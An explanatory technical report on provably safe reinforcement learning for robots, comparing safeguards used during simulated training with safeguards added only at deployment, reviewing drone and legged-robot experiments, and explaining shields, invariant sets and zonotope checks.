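# Provably safe reinforcement learning for robots: safeguards during training and the sim-to-real gap

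## Learned robot controllers, simulation and safeguards

Provably safe reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a robot's controller by trial and error, with a mathematical proof that the robot never enters a dangerous state during or after training. The proof relies on a safeguard, a separate component that checks every action before the robot carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. It does not rely on the learned controller, which is usually a neural network and hard to analyse. Engineers usually train robot controllers in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and move them to the real machine later. A practical question is whether the safeguard must also be present in simulation or can be switched on only when the real robot starts to move.

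### Reinforcement learning on a robot

For example, a small drone that has to follow a path through a room measures its *state* many times a second: position, speed and tilt. A learned rule, the *policy*, maps this state to an *action*, here the thrust of the motors. After each step, the learner receives a *reward*, a number that might increase as the drone gets closer to the path. Nobody tells the learner what the correct action would have been. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the reward comes only after the action and may arrive long after the decision that mattered.

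Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and fifty actions a second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. The sum matters because an action that reduces reward now can lead to much more later, as when a drone with a low battery flies off to recharge. A controller that maximised only the next reward would keep the drone where it was until it fell.

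Since the return depends on future rewards, many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state. Training moves each estimate closer to the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next state. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated returns.

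Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from records, each containing a state, an action, the resulting state and a reward. Algorithms differ in which records they can use, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). *On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), need records produced by the current policy, so old data is no longer useful once the policy changes. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from data generated by other policies, including earlier versions of the current one. The distinction matters for safeguards because a safeguard can change the action the policy proposed, and the record must then contain either the proposed action or the executed one.

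### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

A robot that learns by trial and error fails many times. Bista observes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and real trials are slow and expensive even when nothing breaks. Simulation avoids both problems. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. They credit such simulation with producing walking robots that cope with rough terrain and racing drones that have beaten human champions.

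Every simulator is an approximation. The survey separates the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the *performance gap*, the difference in return when the same policy runs in both. This report uses the more common term *sim-to-real gap* for the second kind of difference, meaning the loss of performance or safety when a policy trained in the simulator runs on the robot. A policy from a crude simulator can still transfer well, and one from a good simulator can transfer badly if it has learned to exploit a small error in the physics.

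Many of the errors are mundane. Simulators often model a motor as delivering the commanded torque instantly, but a real motor lags, its gears have play, and its maximum torque falls when the battery voltage sags. Timing can also differ between simulation and the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a humanoid whose policy updates its joint targets 50 times a second in both, while the lower-level control loop runs 200 times a second in simulation and 500 on the robot.

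In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) trained a reaching policy for a seven-joint arm in simulation and ran it on the physical arm without further training. Under the factory motor controller, the arm's tip strayed from the simulated path by an average of 3.7 centimetres over five trials, so a two-centimetre safety margin that looked ample in simulation would have been too small. A simple hand-tuned motor controller reduced the error to 4.7 millimetres, and one they designed to imitate the simulator's idealised motors reduced it to 2.6 millimetres. Most of the error therefore came from the motors and their low-level control. The arm was home-built with high-ratio gears, and Yamamori and colleagues say that the gap is considerably worse on such machines than on commercial ones.

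The standard remedy for the sim-to-real gap is *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy across many simulators whose masses, friction, delays and sensor noise vary at random, in the hope that the real robot falls within the range. Dao and Fern (2026) point out in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* that this makes the policy tolerant of the gap but does not close it. Wide ranges also prolong training and can make the policy overcautious. Han and Feng (2026) note in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that domain randomisation gives no explicit safety guarantee.

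### Three levels of safety

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into three levels.

The weakest safeguards make safety part of the objective. The engineer subtracts from the reward for each collision, or has the algorithm maximise the return while keeping the expected total penalty for violations below a limit. Neither method needs a model of the robot, which explains much of their popularity. But the learner discovers violations only by committing them, and the finished policy carries no formal guarantee. A limit on the average also permits rare disasters. For example, a policy that crashes once in a hundred runs meets a limit of 0.01 collisions per run. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to such formulations in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*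 because they tolerate rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs.

The next level offers probabilistic guarantees, which use a probabilistic model or data from the system to bound the chance of a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this approach to humanoid and flying robots, with requirements such as keeping the probability of a collision during a run below a set threshold. This is a stronger guarantee than a low average cost, but some collisions remain possible.

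A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs as long as the stated assumptions hold. The verification behind it may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. This requires a *conformant* model, one whose predicted behaviours include everything the real system does. Krasowski and colleagues write that provably safe methods are not applicable where no such model exists. Scale is a further limit. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) test their method on robot tasks with up to ten state variables and describe this as a range where earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical. The seven-joint arm above needs fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

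Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term *provably safe reinforcement learning* for methods that give hard guarantees in both training and operation, which excludes methods that verify a policy only after training. A robot that trained without safeguards in simulation and then received a flawless one would not qualify, even though it would be just as safe in operation as a robot that had the safeguard throughout. Whether safeguards are worth using during simulated training therefore depends on how they affect the policy, not on this definition.

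### The safeguard and its four timings

The safeguard sits between the policy and the robot. At every step, it receives the current state and the proposed action, and outputs an action from the *safe action set*, the actions that a verification procedure has shown to keep the robot safe from then on. Suppose the drone is close to a wall and the policy proposes full thrust towards it. If the drone could no longer stop in time after that action, the safeguard substitutes another, in many designs the safe action closest to the proposed one. This substitution is called an *intervention*. The safeguard is also called a safety filter or, in some work, a shield.

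The safety guarantee depends only on the safeguard. With a sound safeguard, a policy with random weights is as safe as a fully trained one, although it will fly badly. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the robot does its job, which can depend on when the safeguard is active. There are four options for this timing.

- **Never.** Safety then rests on whatever the policy has learned.
- **At deployment only.** *X-Safe* (2026) is an example: a safeguard against collisions for robot arms that needs no additional training and comes with probabilistic guarantees.
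- **In training only.** In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a filter shapes the policies of groups of agents during training, and the agents then run without it.
- **In both.** Oh and colleagues recommend this arrangement, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls the use of the same filter in both phases "critical", although the filter there relies on a learned safety estimate instead of a proof.

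### The claim and its three grounds

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract that safeguards "should be integrated during training to reduce the sim-to-real gap". Its introduction more mildly calls this "desirable" for safety-critical systems and explains why. A policy trained without a safeguard may come to rely on unsafe states or actions. When a safeguard later forbids those, the policy can become suboptimal or fail altogether because it never learned a safe alternative.

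If a drone's shortest route leads through a gap too narrow for any safeguard to allow, a drone trained without a safeguard learns to fly through it. On the real drone, the safeguard stops it in front of the gap every time, and it may hover there indefinitely because it has never practised flying around the gap.

One argument for training with the safeguard is that a policy should train on the system it will later run on, which includes the safeguard. Walter and colleagues cite Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues for this argument, and the latter also give two other reasons that often accompany it. First, a learner that cannot enter unsafe states does not use samples to explore them, so it may need fewer samples in total. Second, if training takes place on hardware, a safeguard prevents damage from the first step.

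Protection is a decisive reason for safeguards when a robot learns in a laboratory or among people, but it is irrelevant when the robot learns in a simulator. Economy applies in both settings, though the safeguard itself adds computation to every step. It concerns the resources used in training and has no direct bearing on the sim-to-real gap. Fit is therefore the only one of the three grounds that supports the claim as Walter and colleagues word it. Their experiments are all numerical, so they can be used to show how safeguards affect learning but not to measure a gap between simulator and robot.

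### Two mismatches

Whether fit reduces the sim-to-real gap depends on what the gap includes. Leaving noise aside, let sim(s, a) be the next state in the simulator after action a in state s, and real(s, a) the next state of the physical robot. Let g(s, a) be the action that the safeguard lets through. A robot with a safeguard then moves to real(s, g(s, a)), whereas a policy trained without one was trained on sim(s, a). The two expressions differ in both the dynamics (real instead of sim) and the action (g(s, a) instead of a).

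One difference is that the safeguard g is missing from training. This *safeguard mismatch*, in which a policy trained without a safeguard runs with one, would exist even if the simulator were perfect. Aljalbout and colleagues list it among the sources of the reality gap, with the example of virtual walls that engineers set up around the real robot but leave out of the simulation. They add that a policy may fail to react properly to safety mechanisms that were absent from training. If the gap is understood this broadly, the claim by Walter and colleagues is sound in principle, because putting the safeguard into the simulator turns sim(s, a) into sim(s, g(s, a)) and removes this difference.

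The other difference, between simulation and reality, is *dynamics mismatch*, the part of the gap that comes from physics, sensing or timing. The robot arm's 3.7 centimetres are an example. This mismatch would exist even without safeguards, and training with a safeguard does not change gearbox friction or sensor delay.

Differences between simulated and real dynamics can change when a safeguard intervenes. If a real drone brakes more slowly than the simulated one, it will approach a wall faster than in training, and the safeguard will intervene in situations where it previously did not. These differences can also invalidate the safeguard's safety proof, which holds only while the safeguard's model covers the real robot's behavior.

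## What happens when a safeguard is added only at deployment

Adding a safeguard to a trained policy does not reduce its performance if the policy outputs only safe actions, because the safeguard never intervenes. Performance drops when unsafe behaviour earned more reward in training than safe behaviour, because the policy has learned to do something the safeguard blocks. The size of the drop depends on what the policy does after the safeguard stops it.

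### How a policy gets stuck

Walter and colleagues argue that a policy trained without a safeguard may have no safe alternative when a safeguard added at deployment blocks its route. This is because once the policy settles on an unsafe route that yields high reward, nearly all its training data comes from that route, so it keeps improving on it and learns little about the others.

A robot may get stuck permanently when a safeguard is added only at deployment, because its trained policy no longer learns. If the safeguard halts a drone in front of a gap, the drone's state stops changing, so the policy outputs the same forbidden action at the next step and the safeguard corrects it in the same way. Some randomness in the actions would move the drone slightly, but it would rarely produce the long sequence of actions needed to take another route.

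According to Walter and colleagues, the worst case, in which the policy fails outright, can occur "for non-convex objective landscapes". The landscape here is the return, pictured as height over all possible policies. Training climbs from wherever it starts. A non-convex landscape can have several hills separated by valleys, and a safeguard in effect fences off the top of one of them. If the best safe policy is on another hill, the policy can't reach it through small adjustments, and after training ends it is no longer adjusted.

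### A gap and a detour

Suppose a drone has to cross a room. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and +20 for reaching the goal, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. Going through a gap in a partition takes 10 steps, for a return of 20 − 10 = +10, but the safeguard blocks this route. Going around the partition takes 16 steps, for a return of 20 − 16 = +4.

A policy trained without the safeguard learns to fly through the gap, because that route returns 10 and the detour returns only 4. When the safeguard is then added at deployment, the drone stops in front of the gap and hovers until the run ends, for a return of −50. A policy trained with the safeguard cannot use the gap, so the best it can learn is the detour, which returns 4 in both training and deployment. Of the 60 points lost when the safeguard is added only at deployment, 6 are due to the safer route's lower return and 54 to adding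 the safeguard late.

The safeguard only makes the gap worthless, so the learner still has to find the detour by exploring. If it explores too little to ever reach the goal, every run returns −50 and the policy trained with the safeguard also ends up hovering.

### When a late safeguard does little harm

The example depends on the drone having two separate routes. Suppose instead that the drone chooses only its cruising speed, and that the return peaks at 3 metres per second and falls off steadily on either side. If the safeguard caps the speed at 2, the policy outputs 3 and the safeguard reduces it to 2, which is the best speed allowed. Training with the cap would have produced the same flight. When the return has a single smooth peak, the safe action nearest to the policy's choice can also be the best safe action.

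Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that a safeguard which picks the closest safe action changes the action as little as possible at that moment but ignores later reward. A policy that was optimal before the corrections can therefore become suboptimal over a long run of decisions, even if each correction is small.

A well-chosen penalty also removes the problem. If the engineer deducts more than 6 points for using the gap, the return for that route drops below +4. The policy then learns the detour without any safeguard in training, and a safeguard added later has nothing to block.

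But the engineer has to set the penalty correctly. The threshold of 6 comes from the difference in length between the two routes, so in a room where the detour is 30 steps longer than the route through the gap, the penalty has to exceed 30. A very high penalty creates another problem. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points per collision and the half-trained drone still clips a wall on some detours. Hovering scores −50 and a clean detour scores +4, so once more than 5.4 per cent of detours end in a collision, hovering has the higher average score, and the drone may settle on hovering before it has learned to fly well.

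The penalty also has to apply to whatever the safeguard forbids, which is usually more than collisions. A skilled policy might fly through the gap without touching the sides and so never incur a collision penalty, but a safeguard that requires a wider margin would still stop it on the real drone.

### Three kinds of training on a simulated drone

Walter and colleagues support their argument with evidence from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, whose main experiment used a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The policy set the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second, and the drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. At each of the 250 steps it received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how close it was to a moving reference point, so a perfect flight would have scored 250. The permitted region was 5 per cent smaller than the figure-eight, so perfect tracking was unsafe and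 every policy had to cut the extremes of the path to stay inside it.

The safeguard was predictive, planning a short distance ahead at every step to check that a safe path remained. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used it to change training in three ways. They filtered actions, so the simulator executed the corrected action instead of the proposed one. They penalised corrections by deducting a weight α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. They also used safe resets, which started each training run from a state where the safeguard could find a safe plan. For comparison, they trained policies without these changes, some with a fixed penalty β for every step that violated the limits. All policies learned with PPO from five random seeds. The policies then flew from a hundred starting states with the safeguard on. The returns below exclude all penalties.

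| Training | Return with safeguard on | Training steps in violation | Change in motor commands | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 82.8% | 16.4 | 2.3 ms |
| Best violation penalty (β = 0.1) | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 67.0% | 4.7 | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 0.22% | 7.5 | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 0.22% | 3.8 | 13.5 ms |

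Adding the safeguard only at deployment hurt the plainly trained policies, as the argument predicts, though far less than it hurt the drone in front of the gap. Their return was 222.1 with the safeguard off and about 22 points lower with it on. Training with the safeguard gave a return about 14 points (7 per cent) higher than plain training did under the same safeguard. Hard constraints during training did not lower the result in this experiment, although Oh and colleagues report a common belief that they interfere with learning.

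The advantage over a tuned penalty is much smaller. Training with a violation penalty of 0.1 and no safeguard gained 10 of those 14 points, and the remaining difference of 3.8 is small compared with the spreads of about 14 on either side. Those spreads include variation between starting states as well as between seeds, so they do not rule out a real advantage, but five seeds are too few to establish one of this size.

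A stronger point in favour of the safeguard is that its return depended less on the chosen weight, α. For α from 0.1 to 10, the return stayed between 210.7 and 214.1, matching or slightly exceeding the best return with any violation penalty, though it fell to 202.4 at α = 100. The violation penalty had a narrower useful range. At β = 1 the return fell to 199.1, no better than plain training, and above 1 the training did not converge. An engineer who doesn't know the right penalty in advance would therefore do better with the safeguard.

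It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from having the safeguard correct actions during training. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the three changes separately and in combination, safe resets and penalising corrections raised the return, while filtering actions mainly brought training violations close to zero. Combining all three gave the best return. Each change needs the safeguard to run during training, but penalising corrections only needs it to calculate the correction, so the simulator can still execute the original action.

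The fall in violations from 82.8 to 0.22 per cent of steps is the largest effect in the experiment, but it matters mainly to someone who wants to train on the real drone. The remaining violations occurred because the safeguard could exceed its limits slightly, with a penalty, whenever it would otherwise have found no solution.

Training with the safeguard took fewer steps, but each step was slower. Plain training needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as training with filtered actions and safe resets. With all three changes, each step took five times as long, so reaching that return in this simulator would have taken roughly twice as much computing time as plain training. This ratio would be lower with a slower simulator or a faster safeguard.

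### Chattering

A safeguard added only at deployment can also make a robot's motion jerky. If the policy keeps driving the robot toward a limit and the safeguard keeps driving it back, the motor commands swing back and forth many times a second, which control engineers call *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how much the commands changed from one step to the next. Smaller changes mean smoother flight.

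Plain training gave a chattering score of 16.4 with a spread of 17.0, so some flights chattered badly and others hardly at all. Training with the safeguard at α = 1 lowered the score to 7.5, and the best violation penalty lowered it to 4.7. A larger correction penalty makes the policy stay further from the limits. At α = 10, the safeguarded policies matched the return of the best violation penalty and flew slightly more smoothly, with a score of 3.8. Both kinds of penalty therefore remove most of the chattering, but the policies with the highest return did not fly the most smoothly.

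### Real flights and the sim-to-real gap

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested policies on a real Crazyflie drone, which had to fly a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The maximum return was 375. They trained all the policies in a simulator that included the drone's internal software, with domain randomisation and added noise, and flew each one five times with the safeguard on. Plain training gave a return of 263.5, training with a violation penalty of 1 gave 311.7, and training with the safeguard at α = 1 gave 316.1.

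The gain over plain training was 20 per cent, nearly three times as large as in simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the safeguard on the real drone was more cautious, because it had to allow for a larger model error, and so changed the policy's environment more. This fits the argument that a policy loses more by not having trained with a safeguard when the safeguard intervenes more. The gain over the penalty was again small, at 1.4 per cent, and the safeguarded policies chattered more than the penalised policy, scoring 199.9 against 143.8. At α = 10 they flew almost as smoothly as the penalised policy but earned less reward, at 305.5. The flights did not include the penalty of 0.1 that had worked best in the simulated task.

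The flights show that the advantage over plain training carries over to a real drone. They do not show that the safeguard narrowed the sim-to-real gap, because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give no simulated returns for the same policies. One policy can outperform another on the real drone even if both lose the same amount of performance in the move from simulation.

Walter and colleagues cite two surveys for their statement about the sim-to-real gap itself, but these support it only indirectly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Salvato, Fenu and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap as a mismatch in performance "caused by the inaccurate representation of the real environment in simulation". Its abstract mentions safety as a reason for training in a simulator. A simulator without the safeguard does represent the deployed robot inaccurately, so the definition can be stretched to cover safeguard mismatch,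 but it plainly refers to physics.

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) attributes the gap to mismatches in sensing and actuation. It reviews remedies including domain randomisation, more accurate simulators and methods that adapt a policy to new data. It mentions safe reinforcement learning as a way to train on real robots but does not survey it. Its closest support for the claim is a remark that a deployed robot may have experiences that were absent from the simulation. A safeguard's intervention would be one such experience. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues would have been a better reference for the claim because it gives the example of virtual walls missing from the simulator.

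### Writing safety into the reward

Since a tuned penalty came so close to the safeguard in both settings, an engineer might prefer to train with a safety penalty in the reward and add the safeguard only at deployment. This is a better plan than relying on a penalty alone, because the penalty would only have to lead the policy to roughly the right behaviour, and the safeguard would catch the remaining errors.

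Walter and colleagues concede that a reward that reliably encoded the safety requirements could in theory prevent the loss at deployment. But they say such rewards are "notoriously difficult" to write without creating unintended incentives, and cite earlier research on misspecified rewards. These incentives arise because the learner maximises the reward as written, even where it differs from what its author intended.

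*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a task with this problem. A simulated robot earns reward for clearing up messes and must avoid obstacles. If it hits an obstacle, a random number of new messes replaces it, so the robot can earn more reward by hitting obstacles and clearing up the messes. A collision penalty larger than the reward for the extra messes could remove this incentive, but the engineer would first have to notice it. The paper also warns that a carelessly chosen penalty may not outweigh the benefit of a shorter, unsafe path.

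A method called VSRL includes a safeguard that locates obstacles in camera images and checks each action against a formally verified model. It replaces an unsafe action with a safe one chosen at random. The experiments compared PPO with and without the safeguard on four tasks. Plain PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the task, and VSRL took none. In a car-following task, where the reward also encourages safe driving, VSRL earned a reward of 967, compared with 529 for plain PPO. On two other tasks, the rewards were equal or nearly equal.

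The mess-clearing task provides weaker evidence than one would expect from its design. VSRL earned −0.225 and plain PPO −0.25, and neither learned to do the job well. The task shows clearly how a reward can encourage unsafe behaviour. But the experiments never added the safeguard to a policy trained without it, so they don't show a capable policy exploiting the loophole and then failing under a late safeguard.

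Misspecification is thus a good reason to distrust penalties in tasks that the engineer doesn't fully understand. But staying inside a box while flying a figure-eight is a task with simple limits, and the simulator detects every violation, so it is unsurprising that a single penalty value worked there.

### Newer comparisons

Few experiments compare adding a safeguard to a finished policy with training under the safeguard. Walter and colleagues compare training with and without a safeguard, but do not test adding one only at deployment. The comparison reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also omits this case. In that comparison, a drifting car learned faster and earned more reward when trained with a safeguard, and it needed fewer corrections as training went on.

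*Turning Safety into Competence* compares training with a safety filter to adding the filter afterwards. Two four-legged robots play a game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. One policy trained in simulation with a learned safety filter. Four others used conventional methods: ending the run at each violation, a fixed penalty, and two algorithms that keep violations below a set limit. The experimenters then added the same filter to the four finished policies. The table gives the percentage of simulated games that each policy won against all the others.

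| Training | Symmetric game: no filter | Symmetric game: filter added | Attack and defence: no filter | Attack and defence: filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Budget, constrained updates | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Budget, adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

The policy trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of its symmetric games and 77.5 per cent of its attack-and-defence games. No policy given the filter only at deployment came within 20 percentage points of it. The filter made these other policies safer in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the symmetric game two of them became about as safe as the policy trained with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* attributes their lower win rates to their continuing to propose unsafe actions in certain states, so that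 the filter keeps interrupting their play.

The result for the fixed penalty differs sharply from the one on the drone, where a penalty almost eliminated the difference. The nature of the tasks probably explains this. The drone's safeguard trims the ends of a path that is otherwise correct, much like the cruising-speed case with its single hill. In the game, a safe attack may need a different manoeuvre from an unsafe one, such as a feint instead of a charge, and trimming a charge does not produce a feint. The comparison is imperfect because the four policies also trained with safety terms in their objectives that the filtered policy did not have. The experimenters also did not try the late filter on real robots.

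Zhang and colleagues better isolate the effect of timing. Their method learns a safety filter together with the policy, without a formal guarantee, and they repeated the training without making the policy act through the filter. In a simulated driving task, the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 per cent. They ran the same test on a point mass that must stay within one metre of the centre, while the reward pulls it towards two metres. The best safe controller for this task, which they could calculate exactly, returns −219.37. The policy trained through the filter reached −220.64, and the policy that didn't act through it during training reached −230.45.

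Part of that loss may come from a worse filter, because a policy that proposes more unsafe actions also gives the filter different data to learn from. But when Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the new policy's returns of 18.46 and −221.09 were close to those of the full method. Whether the policy trains with the filter therefore seems to matter more than whether the two learn at the same time. Removing a filter after training can also hurt performance, as in *CBF-RL* (2025), where a policy trained only with a filter did markedly worse without it.

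A learned filter also requires some of the tuning it was supposed to replace. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, a weight sets how strongly the filter prioritizes safety over staying close to the proposed action. At a quarter of the chosen weight, almost none of the point-mass runs stayed safe. At twice the weight, the driving return fell from 19.20 to 17.92. A safeguard that verifies every action has no such weight, but it needs a model of the robot.

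In one experiment from the same work, a safeguard added only at deployment did almost no harm. A simulated humanoid robot had to walk at a commanded velocity and keep out of protected areas. Without any filter, it earned a return of 2,428 and stayed safe in 80.4 per cent of runs. Adding a conventional safeguard to this finished policy gave a return of 2,362 and kept the robot safe in 99.71 per cent of runs. The policy trained through the learned filter earned 2,365 and stayed safe in 99.95 per cent. The last two returns are nearly equal, and the safety rates correspond to about 12 and 2 unsafe runs out of 4,096. To reach 99.95 per cent, the conventional safeguard needed a stricter setting, which lowered the return to 2,182.

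The near tie probably arose because the late safeguard changes the velocity command that the walking policy receives and leaves the joint movements to the policy. The policy had already learned in training to follow many different velocity commands, so it could follow a corrected one too. If the safeguard had changed the joint movements directly, it could have put the robot into postures that the policy had never had to recover from.

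## How a safeguard finds and enforces safe actions

A safeguard has to test everything that could follow an action, not just its immediate result, and it has to run that test many times a second. A robot can be clear of a person but moving too fast to avoid a collision, whatever it does next. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety by whether the robot can meet its constraints at all future times.

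### From one safe step to all later steps

Krasowski and colleagues begin with the *safe state set*, which contains every state that meets the safety specification, for example every state in which the robot touches nobody. They call the test the *safety function* φ. It takes a state s and an action a:

φ(s, a) = 1 if a is verified as safe in s, and 0 otherwise

The safe action set contains the actions that pass:

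A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}

Because the test may reject safe actions, this set can be smaller than the set of actions that really are safe.

A state is *verified* if it meets the specification and at least one action in it passes the test. For safety to last, φ(s, a) may equal 1 only if every state that could follow the action is verified. This includes states that result from the worst disturbance the model allows, such as the strongest gust of wind or the heaviest permitted load.

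Permanent safety then follows by induction. The robot starts in a verified state, so at least one action passes the test, and the safeguard allows only actions that pass. Any such action leads to another verified state, whatever the disturbance does, so the same argument applies at every later step. This guarantee holds however the policy picks its actions, but not if the robot is switched on in an unverified state.

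As it stands, the definition is circular. An action is safe if it leads to verified states, and a state is verified if it has a safe action. A verification method breaks the circle by supplying a set of states and proving that the robot can always stay inside it. If some controller can keep the robot in the set for ever, whatever the bounded disturbance does, the set is a *robust control invariant set*. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the condition for a set P and a controller π as

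f(x, π(x)) + w ∈ P for every state x in P and every disturbance w in W

where f is the model's prediction of the next state and W is the set of all disturbances the engineer allows for. The methods below differ mainly in how they find or describe such a set.

### Shields for systems with finitely many states

In a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can find the largest such set by working backwards from the unsafe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to reinforcement learning and called the resulting safeguard a shield. The method treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment, in which the environment may do anything the model permits and the controller loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm discards the unsafe states, then every state from which the environment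 can force the system into a discarded one, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to discard. The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are guaranteed to keep the system inside it.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Because of the wear rule, the shield has to look ahead. Opening the valve can add up to 6 litres before it may close again, so a tank at 94 litres could reach its limit of 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

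Alshiekh and colleagues wrote these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and the resulting game had 602 states. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions it could not safely allow under the model of the environment.

Few robots fit this scheme because their position and speed vary continuously, and dividing these into cells quickly produces too many states. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to construct the shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Safeguards for robots also use a region the controller can always keep the robot inside, but they describe it with continuous sets and functions.

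### A robot braking for a person

As an example of the test, a robot travels in a straight line at 1 m/s towards a person standing still 0.4 metres away. It can brake at up to 2 m/s² and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Once it stops, its brakes hold it in place.

A state is verified here if the robot's stopping distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and braking power b, fits into the remaining gap d. An action passes if the distance covered during the step plus the stopping distance afterwards still fits. For a step of length t and an acceleration a, this means

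vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) ≤ d

With the numbers above, the condition becomes

0.1 + 0.005a + (1 + 0.1a)²/4 ≤ 0.4

and holds for accelerations up to about 0.87 m/s². The robot may even speed up a little, because at constant speed it would need only 0.35 of the 0.4 metres.

Now suppose that a slope or an uneven load can change the acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, this disturbance pushes the robot forward during the step and then weakens its brakes from 2 to 1.5 m/s²:

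0.1 + 0.005(a + 0.5) + (1 + 0.1(a + 0.5))²/3 ≤ 0.4

Holding a constant speed could now take 0.47 metres. To pass the test, the robot has to brake by at least about 0.98 m/s². A modest disturbance means the robot must brake when it could otherwise have accelerated, so the safe action set depends strongly on the assumed bounds. Engineers have to derive those bounds from measurements of the real robot.

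The robot needs far more room if a person may walk towards it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula used in industrial safety practice, which adds up the distances involved and assumes a default walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Without the disturbance, the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to stop, during which the person can cover 0.96 metres. Adding the robot's own 0.35 metres gives 1.31 metres. The formula also allows for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, moved these formulas into a normative annex, which makes them part of the standard's requirements.

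Fixed distances of this kind keep people and robots far apart. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that instead track the person continuously and compute everywhere the person and the robot could be in the next moments. These methods let a robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away. This is plausible for a slow arm because, if it can stop within a tenth of a second, the person can come only 0.16 metres closer in that time.

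### Checking reachable sets against an invariant set

The braking robot has two state variables and a formula for its stopping distance. A drone or an arm has more variables and no such formula, so the safeguard has to compute the reachable set, which here means all the states the robot could be in after the next step. It must then check that this whole set lies inside a robust control invariant set.

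Many safeguards represent these sets as *zonotopes*, which are convex, symmetric shapes that a computer can store compactly. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors e₁ to eₘ, called generators, and contains every point

c + ξ₁e₁ + … + ξₘeₘ, with each ξ between −1 and 1

A zonotope with two generators at right angles is a rectangle, and each further generator can add a pair of sides. Walter and colleagues use zonotopes because adding two of them, or passing one through a linear model, produces another zonotope. The safeguard can therefore add an uncertain disturbance to an uncertain prediction exactly.

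If flat faces bound the invariant set, the containment check is short. Each face requires n·x ≤ q for some direction n and limit q. The reachable set satisfies this if its farthest point in that direction does:

n·c + |n·e₁| + … + |n·eₘ| ≤ q

Suppose one face requires a drone's position in metres plus half its speed in metres per second to be at most 2. The predicted next state has position 1.2 and speed 1.0, with errors of up to 0.1 and 0.2. The largest possible sum is 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 1.9, so the predicted state meets this requirement. The safeguard repeats the check for every other face.

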